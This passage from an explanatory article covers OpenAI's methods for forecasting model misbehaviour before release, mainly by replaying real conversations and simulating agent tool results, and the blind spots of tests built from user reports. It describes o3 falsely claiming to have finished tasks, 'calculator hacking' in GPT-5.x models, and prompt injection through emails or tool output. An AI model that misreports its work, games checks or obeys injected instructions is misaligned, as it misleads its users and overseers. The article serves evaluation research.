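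The researchers compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the usual tests did so in 7, about as often as chance would. The sample is small and the researchers work for OpenAI, but the result makes sense because a model can improve on the requests that made its predecessor misbehave and get slightly worse on ordinary ones, which are far more numerous.

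A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. Replay was closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average error, on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was no better. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The method therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for making precise forecasts. OpenAI mainly used it that way before releasing GPT-5.4, and said that a bigger decline in the most serious categories would have led to further investigation.

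The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The results still differed from the live product, although the model and the users' requests were the same, so the error came from the imitation of ChatGPT's tools and settings. With a perfect imitation, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

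Imitation is harder still for agents, because a new model may run commands that the old one never ran, and running them on live systems would be dangerous. The researchers instead had a language model simulate the result of each command in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When this model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past results of similar commands and read-only copies of online services, another model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

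Replaying conversations can also reveal faults that nobody has reported. An automated search of GPT-5.1's replayed answers would have found calculator hacking, a fault users had little chance of seeing, before release. But the researchers already knew about the fault when they ran the search, and it was fairly common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's detection limit as about one case in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

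OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers are also limited because companies usually can't share private conversations. When the researchers instead used WildChat's public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

### What tests made from reports miss

A test covers a failure in the form someone reported, so a model that has switched from goblins to raccoons will pass a test that counts the word "goblin". OpenAI noticed the raccoons and pigeons only because it searched the training data for related words as well as the ones users had mentioned.

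The same problem affects more serious faults. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 on some tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a search tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for saying so. The table compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
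| Deceptive answers when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model rightly declined to answer (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training tasks. GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a public test with many other kinds of questions that have no proper answer. The scores are not strictly comparable because they measure different things, but they suggest that the training corrected the known forms of the failure better than the general tendency.

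Training and testing on the same cases makes it harder to tell whether a fix works on new ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 includes two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or a tool's output try to redirect the model. The company acknowledges that both tests used data from the same collection as the training, so they don't show how the model handles new attacks. A developer that receives 100 reports of a failure could train on some and keep the rest for testing, ideally keeping those that describe the failure differently from the training reports.

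Tests made from reports also leave out the errors that users miss. OpenAI's set of flagged conversations can contain only factual errors that somebody recognised, and *Conv-to-Bench* takes feedback only from users who reacted to an answer.

A test built from user reports can make a worse model look better. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 errors in dates, of which users report 500, and invents 1,000 legal citations, of which they report 20. The developer builds a test from these 520 reports. The next model corrects half of the date errors but none of the invented citations, and it invents another 1,000 citations in answers that used to be right. Its errors fall by 48% on the test, from 520 to 270, but rise by 25% in actual use, from 2,000 to 2,500.

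Replaying recent conversations would reveal the rise if the graders looked up the citations. The developer could also add errors that specialists find in a random audit to the test, and weight each kind of error by its share of the audit instead of its share of the complaints.
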